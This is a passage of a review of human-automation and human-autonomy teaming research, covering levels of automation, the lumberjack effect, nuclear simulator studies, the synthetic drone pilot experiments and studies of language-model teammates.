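Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995. People made navigation decisions under five conditions, four of which used an expert system, a program that applies rules of the kind a human expert would use. In the first condition, people had no help. In the second, the system made a recommendation and the person decided. In the third, called "consensual AI", the system acted if the person agreed. In the fourth, "monitored AI", it acted unless the person objected. In the fifth, full automation, it acted on its own. Then the expert system failed, and everyone had to decide alone.

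People who had worked with more automation tended to know less about the situation, and they took longer to make decisions after the failure. Those under full automation scored worst in a chart of correct answers from the experiment, reproduced by MITRE, an American research organisation. Endsley and Kiris thought the likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since people who watch a system choose a route can overlook most of the information they would have to work through to choose one themselves. The level of automation made no reliable difference to how hard people felt they were working.

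Intermediate levels reduced the loss, so the experiment became an argument for using levels in design. A designer could look for a level that gives people real help but still makes them think.

### Eighteen experiments combined

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments. They compared systems by "degree of automation", which goes up if a system has a higher level at one of the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues described, or if the automation extends to a later stage. A system that recommends a treatment therefore has a higher degree than one that only offers a diagnosis. Some pairs of systems have no clear order, such as one that does a lot at an early stage and one that does a little at a later stage, but none of the 18 experiments compared such a pair.

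Few of the studies had reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used ranks. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people do significantly better with the highest than with the other two, which don't differ significantly from each other. The degrees get ranks 1, 2 and 3, and the results get ranks 1.5, 1.5 and 3. Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to +1, is then 0.82, whether the highest degree improved performance by 5% or by 50%. A tau of zero means that the experimenters found no significant difference, which can happen because there is no effect or because the experiment was too small to detect one.

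Onnasch and colleagues then averaged the correlations.

| What the experimenters measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

This is the lumberjack effect, named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a system that helps surgeons navigate inside a patient. A more automated version should make the surgeon faster and more accurate while it works, but should also do more harm if it makes an error.

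The evidence that automation improves performance when it works is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces awareness or harms performance after a breakdown. Performance with working automation improved in 12 of the 16 experiments and got worse in one. Performance after a breakdown got worse in five of nine experiments, and awareness got worse in five of 11 and improved in two. The awareness experiments also used different measures. Some experimenters asked people what was happening, while others counted errors, such as following bad advice, as signs that people didn't know. The workload result is weaker than its published p-value of .056 suggests, because the t statistic beside it (−1.28, from 12 experiments) corresponds to a p-value of about .11.

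Onnasch and colleagues also looked for a point at which the drawbacks of automation increase sharply, and thought they had found one between analysing information and choosing an action. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. They advised designers who worry about breakdowns to keep people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions. Their conclusion may well be right, and it fits what Endsley and Kiris thought about passive processing. But only two of the six experiments that crossed the boundary measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers, including Onnasch, ran both.

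The meta-analysis is also evidence against the idea that a medium level of automation is best. Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation below which the benefits come without drawbacks, and concluded that each increase seems to add some risk.

### The automation conundrum

Endsley's automation conundrum extends this worry to autonomous machines. The conundrum is that the better these machines get, the less ready people are to take over. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) includes California figures on how far self-driving test cars went between disengagements, when the human driver has to resume control. Google's cars averaged 1,244 miles in 2015 and 5,596 in 2017. Test drivers in 2017 therefore took over less than a quarter as often per mile as in 2015, which gave them less practice and longer stretches in which to stop paying attention.

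Her oversight model, from *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), is meant to show designers what they can do about this. In the model, people's awareness depends on where they direct their attention and how actively they are engaged. Someone who trusts the machine and has other work to do will look at it less. Designers can affect engagement through the level and timing of automation, and through how detailed people's instructions have to be, from steering by hand to setting a goal. They can also improve the display so that people can see what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next.

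The 18 experiments support only part of the conundrum, which is about reliability as well as the amount of automation, because the meta-analysis compared only amounts. The average correlation with awareness was also fairly weak, and one of Endsley's own experiments goes against it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), her study with Kaber of a dynamic control task, found that people tended to have better awareness and report more workload at higher levels. The conundrum could still hold for the very reliable machines Endsley has in mind, but an experiment lasting an hour or two is a poor test of that, since even one failure in an afternoon would be frequent for an autopilot.

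### Professionals in realistic simulators

Most of the people in the 18 experiments were students who had learned the task shortly beforehand. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four experiments used anyone else, and argue that those four give designers of complex workplaces very little evidence. They later added two experiments in nuclear control room simulators. The table gives their correlations for the main measures, with a dash where the experimenters took no corresponding measurement.

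| Task and participants | Performance with working automation | Performance after breakdown | Workload | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing drones (military staff new to the task) | −0.82 | – | – | 0 |
| Scheduling several drones (serving military personnel) | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Air traffic control (controllers) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flying in a full simulator (airline pilots) | +1 | – | – | – |
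| Nuclear procedures, first experiment | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear procedures, second experiment | 0 | – | 0 | +1 |

The first four rows don't show a consistent pattern. One experiment found a benefit while the automation worked, one found a disadvantage and two found neither. The missing results, marked with dashes, matter at least as much as the reported ones. Half the cells for these four experiments are empty in the original table, which has two more columns for secondary tasks. Only one of the four experiments tested the most important prediction, that people do worse after a breakdown if they had more automation before it. It found no effect, which could just mean that the experiment was too small.

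The pilots' row also has no failure score, apparently because the meta-analysis counted only complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand. Yet Onnasch and colleagues cite that experiment as an example of the trade-off, in which people did better with automation until it failed and then did worse. The participants in the two drone experiments weren't doing their normal jobs either, so the controllers and the pilots were the only real professionals. Before the nuclear experiments, then, there was little evidence either way about professionals.

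The second nuclear experiment is the main evidence against the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the plant and its control room. A computerised system helped the crews through procedures at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual. The crews' awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews handled failures.

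Wickens and colleagues made five objections. The most serious is that the automation that varied was not the thing that failed.

The crews were testing a pressure relief system, and the failure was a valve that didn't close. The computerised procedures kept working and may have helped the crews deal with the valve. People who get more help from a working system should handle a stuck valve at least as well as people who get less, so this result doesn't conflict with the lumberjack effect.

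The objection about awareness is almost as strong. The experimenters measured awareness by asking operators how important various plant readings were at that moment. Wickens and colleagues reply that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open or closed, and that general knowledge of the plant would also produce good answers. Jamieson and Skraaning defend the measure by pointing out that it detected differences between scenarios in other experiments in the same laboratory. This shows that the measure is sensitive to something, but not that operators would have noticed a mistake by the procedure system.

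Wickens and colleagues also thought eight crews per condition might be too few to reveal a difference in handling failures. They noted that the experiment did not measure routine performance, which is needed to test the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged this in 2020, although their earlier table had entered a zero for routine performance.

The remaining objection is that operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulties did support the lumberjack effect, with a statistically significant difference (F(3,63) = 5.12). Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) report this in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides on four nuclear studies. They gave the ratings less weight because they had found no matching difference in performance. Operators can be wrong about their own performance, but the ratings were the only measure in the experiment for which operators were asked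 directly about the problem.

The first nuclear experiment, in a French simulator in 2002, partly fits the trade-off. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient, but the experiment found no effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. It was a weak test, though. The statistics imply a very small sample, perhaps six people, and participants worked alone and didn't have to use the automated procedures. The slides on the experiment describe them as licensed operators in one place and as mostly engineers in another.

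A third study, from 2009, looked for out-of-the-loop episodes directly. Automation brought a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers combined performance scores, awareness scores, video, interviews and the judgement of a process expert, who pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to lose track of what was happening. They identified 17 probable episodes and 127 cases in which the operators had stayed in the loop. After experts reviewed the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. The result is encouraging for highly automated plants, but the study was exploratory. It also varied factors such as staffing and displays instead of the level of automation, so nobody knows how the same crews would have performed with less automation.

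The nuclear studies are a good reason not to assume that results from students apply to professionals. But they don't show that professionals are immune to the out-of-the-loop problem, because no licensed crew in these studies clearly had to cope when automation it had been relying on failed.

### The 2018 exchange

The dispute over evidence was part of a broader dispute about whether levels of automation are worth keeping. In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a paper by Kaber with replies from other specialists. Kaber accepted that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results, and that levels are of little use to designers if nobody can connect them to how people perform. He wanted researchers to describe in more detail how people respond to each level and to build finer frameworks from those descriptions. As an example, he revised the levels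 of driving automation, giving the driver more to do at level 3, particularly in navigation and in monitoring the surroundings.

Jamieson and Skraaning thought a finer scale would make things worse because it would need more data to support it. They quoted a 1985 warning that enough data on human performance did not exist and probably never would. Kaber had said that research on levels of automation was in its infancy, and they replied that it was already 65 years old. He had also argued that designers should keep using levels until they had something better. They answered that a theory can deserve rejection even if nobody has a replacement.

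Their argument about data is persuasive for exact predictions. Nobody can say how many seconds a crew will need to take over at level 6, and another decade of experiments may not change that. But a rough prediction can be useful without much data. For example, the prediction that people will be slower when the automation fails is enough to justify a training budget.

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, took roughly this view. He argued that researchers could address some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying the trade-off model in some respects and elaborating it in others. Endsley defended levels in a reply, describing them in its title as "a key aspect of autonomy design".

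Sheridan, who helped invent the ten-level scale, was less hopeful than either. According to EE World Online, he suggested that a science of dividing work between people and machines may be unachievable, and that designing large systems will remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. His book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* says that the 1978 paper was meant to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and was never meant to guide design. If so, critics are right that the scale gives designers poor guidance, but their complaint should be directed at the people who later used it for that purpose.

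Researchers still use levels of automation, particularly in the nuclear industry. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, studied how the level of automation affects workload, performance and trust for the American nuclear regulator. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, examined workload and trust in a simulated emergency. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) derived a new set of levels from a diagram of the steps between noticing a fault and acting on it, which is much the kind of refinement Kaber had asked for. Driving studies have also been inconsistent, disagreeing about whether partial automation changes drivers' workload, so Vasta and Biondi (2025) carried out a meta-analysis in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual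 Behavior and Engagement*.

### Four drones at four levels

Most of these experiments give one person one automated system, but in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) gave each participant four simulated drones, which they called teammates. The drones flew four desert routes and photographed soldiers, and someone then had to mark each target as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end of each five-minute mission, the participant chose the safest route for a convoy.

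Each participant worked at four levels of automation, in varying order. In the manual condition, the drones detected targets and the participant classified them. In the advice condition, a drone also suggested a classification. In the consent condition, the drone filled in the classification and the participant confirmed or changed it. In the veto condition, the drone filed its own classification, which the participant could review and correct afterwards. On the ten-level scale, the veto condition is level 7 rather than level 6, because the drone filed its answer without waiting for a veto. The manual condition was also only partly manual, because the drones flew themselves and detected targets throughout.

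The drones found targets equally well at every level of automation, missing two in each mission. In the advice, consent and veto conditions, they also classified targets and mislabelled two. Only their permission to act differed between those three conditions, so the experiment separates freedom from capability better than most.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
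| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose the wrong route (of 41) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness (out of 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Participants identified significantly more targets in the consent and veto conditions than in the other two, with less stress and a lower workload. The effects did not increase evenly with the level of automation. Going from no advice (level 1) to advice (level 4) changed almost nothing. Participants still had to examine every picture, and several said that it felt like the manual condition. Going from advice to consent (level 5) produced most of the improvement, although it only saved people from choosing an item on a menu. The wording may have contributed, since the drones "thought" something at level 4 and had "marked" it at level 5.

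Rebensky and colleagues conclude that consent was the best arrangement, because participants in the veto condition corrected fewer mislabelled targets and found fewer targets that the drones had missed. They suspect complacency, which is plausible and fits the lumberjack effect, but they report no significance tests for these errors. The results for routes differ by at most four people out of 41. They found no significant difference between consent and veto on the measures they did test.

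By the paper's figures, the drones alone would have classified 22 of 26 targets correctly, or about 85%, which is roughly what people managed in the manual condition. Participants' checking therefore added around four percentage points in the consent and veto conditions, a small contribution for someone watching four video feeds.

The level of automation had no significant effect on trust. However, Rebensky and colleagues had removed six of their 49 participants for giving unusual trust ratings or taking an unusual number of photographs by hand, which was their measure of distrust. They may have removed the people whose trust varied most.

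Between 10% and 20% of participants in each condition skipped the question about how far the team worked to coordinate its activities, although they answered the others. Rebensky and colleagues suspect that these participants didn't think there was any coordination. Calling the drones teammates and giving them names such as Maverick had apparently not made them a team. The participants may have been right, because the drones never communicated their plans and didn't require any information about what the participant intended.

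### What a fixed task leaves out

In all these experiments, the researchers fixed the task beforehand and varied how much of it the machine did. This is good practice, because if the task changed along with the level of automation, nobody could tell which had caused a difference in the scores. But it also builds the substitution myth into the experiments, since only the division of work can change.

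The drones in the experiment by Rebensky and colleagues could only fly their routes and sort targets into three categories. A drone with more autonomy might leave its route to follow a suspicious vehicle, or recommend that the convoy wait until dark. The operator would have to find out why the drone had left, decide whether another should cover the gap, and perhaps reconsider the whole mission. A score for targets correctly identified doesn't measure this work, and it might fall when the drone does something more useful.

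For the same reason, we can learn very little from these experiments about whether people underestimate autonomy, meaning that they are unprepared for behaviour that nobody specified. The designers had specified everything the machines could do, including their mistakes. The experiments mostly detect the opposite error, in which people rely on a machine too much and miss its failures.

One of the nuclear studies shows how hard it is to compare levels of automation when the task varies. In 1998, researchers in Norway built six scenarios in which the amount of automation depended on the work, as in a real plant, and experts classified each scenario as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the classifications from records of how many automatic devices had been active and for how long. They used several formulas, and almost any scenario could come out high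 or low depending on the formula. They took this as a sign that levels may not exist outside the laboratory. It could also mean that they were counting the wrong things, since the number of active devices is weak evidence of who was making the decisions.

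## Controlled experiments with autonomous agents as team members

In most experiments on levels of automation, the machine does part of one person's task. In other experiments, researchers have given an agent a whole job in a team, so it has to exchange information with people who have other jobs. These experiments can measure teamwork as well as taskwork.

### The synthetic pilot

The best-known example is the synthetic teammate project, run by the US Air Force Research Laboratory and researchers in Arizona. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes its main experiment, in which teams of three flew a simulated drone to photograph ground targets. The pilot controlled the drone's heading, altitude and speed. The navigator planned the route and passed on any limits on speed and altitude. The photographer set the camera and took the pictures.

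None of the three could do the job alone. For each target, the navigator had to tell the pilot about the next point on the route. The pilot and the photographer then had to agree on an altitude and speed that suited the camera. Once the picture was taken, the photographer had to tell the other two whether it was good, so that the drone could move on. They communicated by text chat.

Thirty three-person teams each flew five drone missions of up to 40 minutes in a seven-hour session. In ten teams, the pilot was a novice, like the other two members. In another ten, the pilot was an experimenter who knew the task well and followed a script for asking for information and passing it on at the right moments. In the last ten, the pilot was a computer program.

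The program ran on ACT-R, a computer model of human cognitive processes such as remembering and learning a skill. The program had about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and it could read and write messages and fly the drone. By this report's working definition it had only modest autonomy, since engineers wrote the rules. Its human teammates also had to follow a template when they wrote to it, because it couldn't handle the variety of ordinary chat. But nobody specified when the messages would arrive or what would be missing from them, so the program had to work out for itself when to ask, answer or act.

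| Average result | Program as pilot | Novice as pilot | Expert as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target (maximum 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates given | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

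Teams lost points for alarms, missed targets and slow photography. On this team score, the teams with the program did about as well as the novice teams, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the program was a significantly worse pilot than the novices, and its teams took longer over each target. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018), a journal article on the same experiment, concludes that a program could become a full member of a team but would first need to get better at working with the others.

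With only ten teams of each kind, similar average scores are not enough to establish that two kinds of team are equally good. The averages also don't show that the program's teams got worse between the first mission and the last, while the novice teams stayed about level and the expert's teams improved.

In four of the 50 missions, the program acting as pilot stopped responding, even though its teammates were writing to it properly and on time. Cooke and colleagues treated these scores as missing and filled them in with statistical estimates, which favors the program. If the estimates were close to the average, scoring the four missions as zero would lower the program's team score to about 270, which is still no worse than the novices' score. So the estimates probably don't explain the main result, but the four failures matter to anyone thinking of using such a program.

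### Flying alone and flying with people

In 120 test runs before the experiment, with simple programs in the other two roles, the synthetic pilot averaged 889, well above the novices' 765. With human teammates, it averaged 608. The program was good at taskwork but did much worse when the same work required teamwork. The flying was much the same in both settings, but people send messages late, leave things out and change their minds.

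Some of the drop may come from software faults. The program's scores varied about three times as much as the novices', which suggests that a few missions went very badly while others went fairly well. Even so, a fault that appears when people join the team is a reason not to judge an agent by its solo tests.

The researchers also looked at who volunteered information. They call passing on information before anyone asks "pushing" and requesting it "pulling". According to Lyons and colleagues, human teams whose members push information generally do better, and the best teams get what they need with fewer requests.

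An earlier experiment in the project, with all-human teams, shows why pushing information helps. Recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a chat message, and teams with shorter delays scored higher. If the photographer has to ask for the altitude, the team waits once for the pilot to see the question and again for the photographer to see the answer, but it waits only once if the pilot volunteers the altitude.

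A pilot can fly the drone perfectly without ever volunteering its altitude, but the photographer then has to remember to ask, ask in time and notice if no answer comes. The program's teams gave fewer status updates than the others. A manager who counted the program only as replacing one pilot would miss the photographer's extra work.

Cooke and colleagues go further and conclude that the program's teams did more pulling than pushing. Their counts don't support this very well. The program's teams did repeat requests more often, but all the averages were below one. They asked about each other's status less often than the other teams, with 5.5 inquiries in the first mission against 14.2 for the novice teams and 17.9 for the expert's. Inquiries fell with practice in the other teams, which may mean that their members learned to anticipate each other. The program's teams showed no such improvement,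 ending at 5.8, but they had started below the novices' final count of 7.4 and had little room to fall.

It seems more accurate to say that the program's teams exchanged less information of both kinds. The message template may have contributed, since people write less freely when they have to follow one. Josten (2026), in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, also warns against reading much into message counts. He counts a message as evidence of a team thinking together only if someone takes it up and it changes what the team understands or plans. The slower work at each target is therefore better evidence of a coordination problem than the message counts.

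The expert pilots, who did best on almost everything, were following a script for when to ask for information and when to give it. A designer could therefore specify much of the good teamwork in this task in advance. The program may have lacked good rules for sharing information, which would be a gap in its automation rather than its autonomy.

### A human pilot described as a machine

People might also work badly with a program because they expect it to be bad. Cooke and colleagues tested this before the program was ready, using 20 teams that each had a human pilot in another room. They told half of the teams that the pilot was synthetic.

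The description made almost no difference to performance, with average team scores of 256 for the teams with a supposedly synthetic pilot and 259 for the rest. Teammates who thought they were working with a machine rated the pilot more highly and were keener to work with the pilot again. They also gave more suggestions (696 in total against 511), which Cooke and colleagues interpret as a need to control the machine, but the overall difference was not statistically significant.

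Many participants may not have believed the story. Afterwards, 90% of those with a supposedly synthetic pilot said they had suspected it was human, although the question itself may have given them the idea. With that caveat, the result makes prejudice less likely to explain the program's difficulties in the main experiment, which are better explained by how the program behaved.

### Failures and unexpected events

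During the main experiment, the researchers introduced surprises such as a new target mid-mission. Teams with an expert pilot had odds of handling a surprise successfully that were about four times those of the novice teams and seven times those of the program's teams. The program's teams did worse than the novices, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers then looked for patterns in the conversations by recording which of the three members sent a message in each minute and calculating how much of the resulting sequence consisted of repeated patterns. In three example teams, the figure was 52% with the program, 34% with a novice pilot and 47% with the expert. O'Neill concludes in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research* that the best teams mix stability with change as the situation requires, while teams with agents are too rigid. This may be right,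 but a long silence also produces a very regular pattern. Silences accounted for part of the program's high figure, so some of the apparent rigidity may just be a lack of messages.

A later experiment in the same laboratory tested failures more directly. A trained experimenter in another room imitated the synthetic pilot, and each team flew ten missions in two sessions, a week or two apart. Some failures were in the automation, such as a display giving the wrong distance to the current target. Others were failures of autonomy, in which the supposed agent misbehaved. In the last mission, each team also faced a simulated cyberattack.

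As the missions went on, teams overcame more of the automation failures but fewer of the autonomy failures, even though their overall performance improved and they volunteered more information with practice. They also handled the cyberattack badly.

This is some of the most relevant evidence on whether people are ready for behaviour that nobody told them to expect. The explanation may be that people can learn to notice when a wrong number on a display contradicts something else they know, while an agent's odd action could be a mistake or could have a good reason behind it. The longer the agent has behaved well, the easier it may be to assume a good reason. This is a guess, and the two kinds of failure may not have been equally hard to spot. The experimenters also chose when each one happened. Teams that missed the agent's failures may have been overestimating its competence rather than underestimating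 its freedom to act.

### Explaining what an agent intends

One way to make an agent's behaviour easier to judge is to have it show its reasons. Many of these experiments use a model of transparency that Jessie Chen and others developed at the US Army Research Laboratory. It has three levels:

1. The agent shows what it is doing and what it is trying to achieve.
2. It also shows its reasoning, including the limits it is working within.
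3. It also shows what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is.

These levels correspond to the three parts of situation awareness. Suppose a route planner wants to send a drone around a valley. At the first level, it shows the operator the new route. At the second, it also shows that it is avoiding fog. At the third, it adds that the detour will take six minutes and that the fog has about a 30% chance of clearing before then. The levels describe how much the agent tells people, so they are independent of the ten-level scale. A planner can be fully transparent or reveal nothing, whether it only gives advice or acts without asking.

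In the route planner experiment that Lyons and colleagues describe, showing people the reason for a new route doubled compliance. Without the reason, people who trusted the planner more were more likely to follow its advice, but this correlation disappeared when the reason was shown. A plausible reading is that people rely on their general opinion of the machine when they can't see its reasons, and judge each recommendation separately when they can.

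That would be a considerable benefit, because general trust in an agent is a poor guide to whether a particular recommendation is good. But higher compliance helps only if the extra advice people follow is right, and a persuasive explanation of a bad route could do harm. A better experiment would include some bad recommendations and count how many of them people reject.

Other experiments on transparency have had mixed results. In some, people performed better and trusted the agent more when it revealed more about itself. In others, their workload rose, presumably because they had more to read. Researchers have also worried that people become complacent at both extremes of transparency, checking too little because they can't see the agent's reasoning or because they can see it and find it reassuring. Information about an agent's weaknesses seems to help. People who knew that an agent was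 unreliable trusted it more, and did better with it, than people who had to find out for themselves.

### Seventy-six studies and the ten-level scale

O'Neill's slides summarise a review of 76 empirical articles on human-autonomy teams, which he wrote with McNeese and two other researchers. It is the main overview of this field, and its findings are mostly what one would expect from the synthetic pilot:

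- Teams with agents tend to perform worse than all-human teams.
- Agents need to get better at anticipating what their teammates will need.
- Training a team together helps consistently.
- The quality of communication matters more reliably than the amount.

It also found, more surprisingly, that agents were no more useful on difficult tasks, and that more autonomous agents tended to produce better results.

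To select the articles, the reviewers used the ten-level scale to decide which machines count as autonomous. They classified machines at levels 2 to 4, which only advise, as having no autonomy, those at levels 5 and 6 as having partial autonomy, and those at level 7 and above as having high autonomy. The agent must also have a distinct role in the team and depend on the other members, so an airbag doesn't qualify even though it is at level 10.

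The boundary between levels 4 and 5 produces odd results. In Rebensky and colleagues' experiment with four drones, it falls between the advice and consent conditions. Under the reviewers' rule, the drones were tools when they gave advice but could be autonomous teammates when they asked for consent, although the only change was that they were allowed to fill in a menu.

The rule also affects what the finding about greater autonomy means. Fifteen of the articles compared different levels of autonomy, and in 11 of those the more autonomous agent just did more tasks. These 11 compared amounts of automation, much like the experiments on the lumberjack effect, and provide very little evidence about machines that choose what to do in situations nobody specified.

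Researchers in this field say they have moved on from automation, but the review used the automation scale to decide which studies belong to the field. Berretta and colleagues criticise this choice and argue that levels of automation can't describe complex relations between people and machines. O'Neill himself says researchers need to examine whether the scale is enough to tell a teammate from a tool. The scale did have a practical use, because the reviewers needed a rule they could apply to 76 published descriptions, and permission to act is easier to find in a methods section than the ability to handle surprises. But the review can't be used as evidence that autonomy differs in kind from automation, because its definition treats the difference as a matter of degree.

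The field has not since settled on another definition. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) still defines autonomy as "a higher level of automation", and says in the same sentence that autonomy involves self-determination while automation depends on external control. Theorists have argued over these two positions for years.

A different weakness affects the conclusion that all-human teams do better, because the review's examples for it come largely from the synthetic teammate project. Of the 76 articles, 18 used that project's simulator. The 76 articles cover fewer than 76 experiments, since the review counted articles separately if they reported different measures from the same data. As the table above shows, the project's main experiment found that a team with the program matched a novice team on the overall score and lost clearly only to a team with an expert.

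McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, thinks that mixed teams lag mainly because nobody designed the agents to work in teams. He also cites his own 2021 experiment, in which mixed teams beat all-human ones, and says that the result depends heavily on how complex the task is. If he is right, the poor results so far are due more to the particular agents researchers built than to agents in general.

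A more recent review, *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), is broader but less useful for this question. It covers 104 studies of human-AI teaming published between 2015 and 2025, selected from 1,084 records, and lists autonomy as the main subject of only six. Performance was the most common subject, followed by trust and then by explanations and transparency. Since 2020, researchers have moved from demonstrations in controlled settings towards applied work with higher stakes, such as healthcare and emergency response.

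Kargarnovin and colleagues conclude that teaming works best when people can form accurate expectations of the AI and adjust how much they delegate at each phase of the work. This agrees with the synthetic pilot experiments, but it is hard to know how much weight the agreement deserves, because the review counts careful and poor experiments equally. They say they chose a systematic review partly because it involves judging the quality of each study, but they made no formal assessment of quality because the studies were too different from each other.

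### Is the combination better than the better party alone?

The usual argument for teaming is that people and machines have different strengths, so together they should do better than either alone. Lyons and colleagues give the example of novice chess players who teamed up with a program and beat masters. The example doesn't show how well the program would have done without the novices, and today's chess programs beat any master without human help.

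Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone made the missing comparison for a wide range of tasks in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, their 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. They compared each combination of people and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. Suppose a doctor alone reads 70% of scans correctly, an AI system alone reads 90% correctly, and the doctor using the system reads 85% correctly. The combination is much better than the doctor alone but worse than the system alone.

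Across the experiments, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, although they did better than people alone. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved making decisions, while there were gains in tasks that involved creating something. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better, probably because people couldn't tell when to overrule it.

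This is a serious problem for the claim that teaming is valuable in itself, but it is less decisive for teams like the drone crews. In most of the experiments, an AI system advised a person on a decision that either could have made alone. In a drone crew, the navigator, pilot and photographer can't do each other's jobs, so the team can't be compared with its better member working alone. The experiment by Rebensky and colleagues is closer to the usual arrangement, and in it people and drones together did slightly better than either the drones alone or people working by hand.

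Later reviews have not overturned the result. A healthcare review, which Kargarnovin and colleagues summarise, found that AI often improved clinicians' performance, but that the pair rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone, which is called strong complementarity. Another review found that teams that included AI had lower trust, weaker shared understanding and more trouble coordinating than all-human teams.

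AI systems have also improved a great deal since the experiments in the meta-analysis. If its pattern still holds, adding a person probably lowers the score on more tasks now than it did then. There can still be good reasons to keep the person, such as having someone responsible for the outcome, but doing so would often not raise the average score.

### Language models as teammates

The synthetic pilot needed a template because it understood so little ordinary language. Agents built on language models don't have that problem, so experiments with them are a better test of whether poor conversation limited the earlier agents.

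The largest experiment of this kind is Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025). They randomly assigned more than 2,200 people to work with either another person or an AI agent, and asked each pair to produce advertisements for a think tank. The partners shared a workspace where both could send messages and edit the text and images. The pairs made about 11,000 advertisements, and Ju and Aral ran a selection of them online, where they appeared about five million times.

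People paired with an AI produced at least 50% more per worker than people paired with each other. Their text was also better, but the pairs of people made better images. In the online test, advertisements from the two kinds of pair did about equally well.

The productivity figure is per human worker, and a pair of people has two workers while a person with an agent has only one. If the person with an agent produces 50% more per worker, that team still makes only three quarters as many advertisements as the two people. That is an excellent result for an employer who pays by the hour, but it doesn't mean that the agent was a better partner than a person would have been.

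People exchanged more messages with the AI agent than with a human partner, though fewer of them were social. They also spent less time editing text directly and more time telling the agent what they wanted. Language models therefore seem to have removed the shortage of communication that held back the synthetic pilot's teams in the drone experiments. But people now spent a good part of the session giving instructions, which is work that a count of tasks handed over to the machine would leave out.

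Writing an advertisement is also a weak test of teamwork, because either partner could have done it alone and a late message at worst slowed the draft. Overcooked, a cooking game that researchers often use to test teams of people and agents, has the same weakness. One player can make and serve the soup without help, so an agent can earn a high score while ignoring its partner. The drone task is harder to pass this way, because a pilot who ignores the photographer gets no good pictures.

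### Who plays the agent, and for how long

In many of these experiments, a hidden person plays the agent, which researchers call the Wizard of Oz method. This lets them study machines that nobody can build yet and keep the machine's behaviour the same for every team. But the "agent" then has only as much autonomy as its script allows, and the researchers have planned any surprising behaviour.

An experiment's script can also prevent an agent from showing initiative. In *When robots reshape teams* (2026), a search-and-rescue experiment, a commander and a safety officer worked with a navigator who was either a person or a robot controlled by an experimenter. Both kinds of navigator gave the same prompts, and only when a teammate used a set phrase to ask for suggestions. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of having a robot in the team, but because neither navigator could volunteer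 anything, the experiment can't detect the shortcoming that seemed to matter in the synthetic pilot.

Another limitation, which O'Neill notes, is that the teams in the 76 articles were mostly students brought together for the experiment to do simulated tasks with few consequences. Most teams met for a day or less. A squadron would have months to learn an agent's habits, which could make its members better at noticing odd behaviour or more inclined to ignore it. The decline in spotting the imitation pilot's failures suggests the second, but that experiment lasted only ten missions.

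Researchers also didn't always check whether participants saw the agent as a member of the team, even though the review's definition of a human-autonomy team requires that they do. Only 15 of the 76 articles measured coordination, while 70 measured performance.

Most of the teams were small, even compared with a drone crew. In 65 of the 76 articles the team had a single agent, and in 45 of those the agent worked with one person. Only one article had a team with several people and several agents. A pair has one relationship to manage, but a team of three people and three agents has 15, and someone has to notice when two of the agents are working from different plans.

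## Robot trials of shared autonomy

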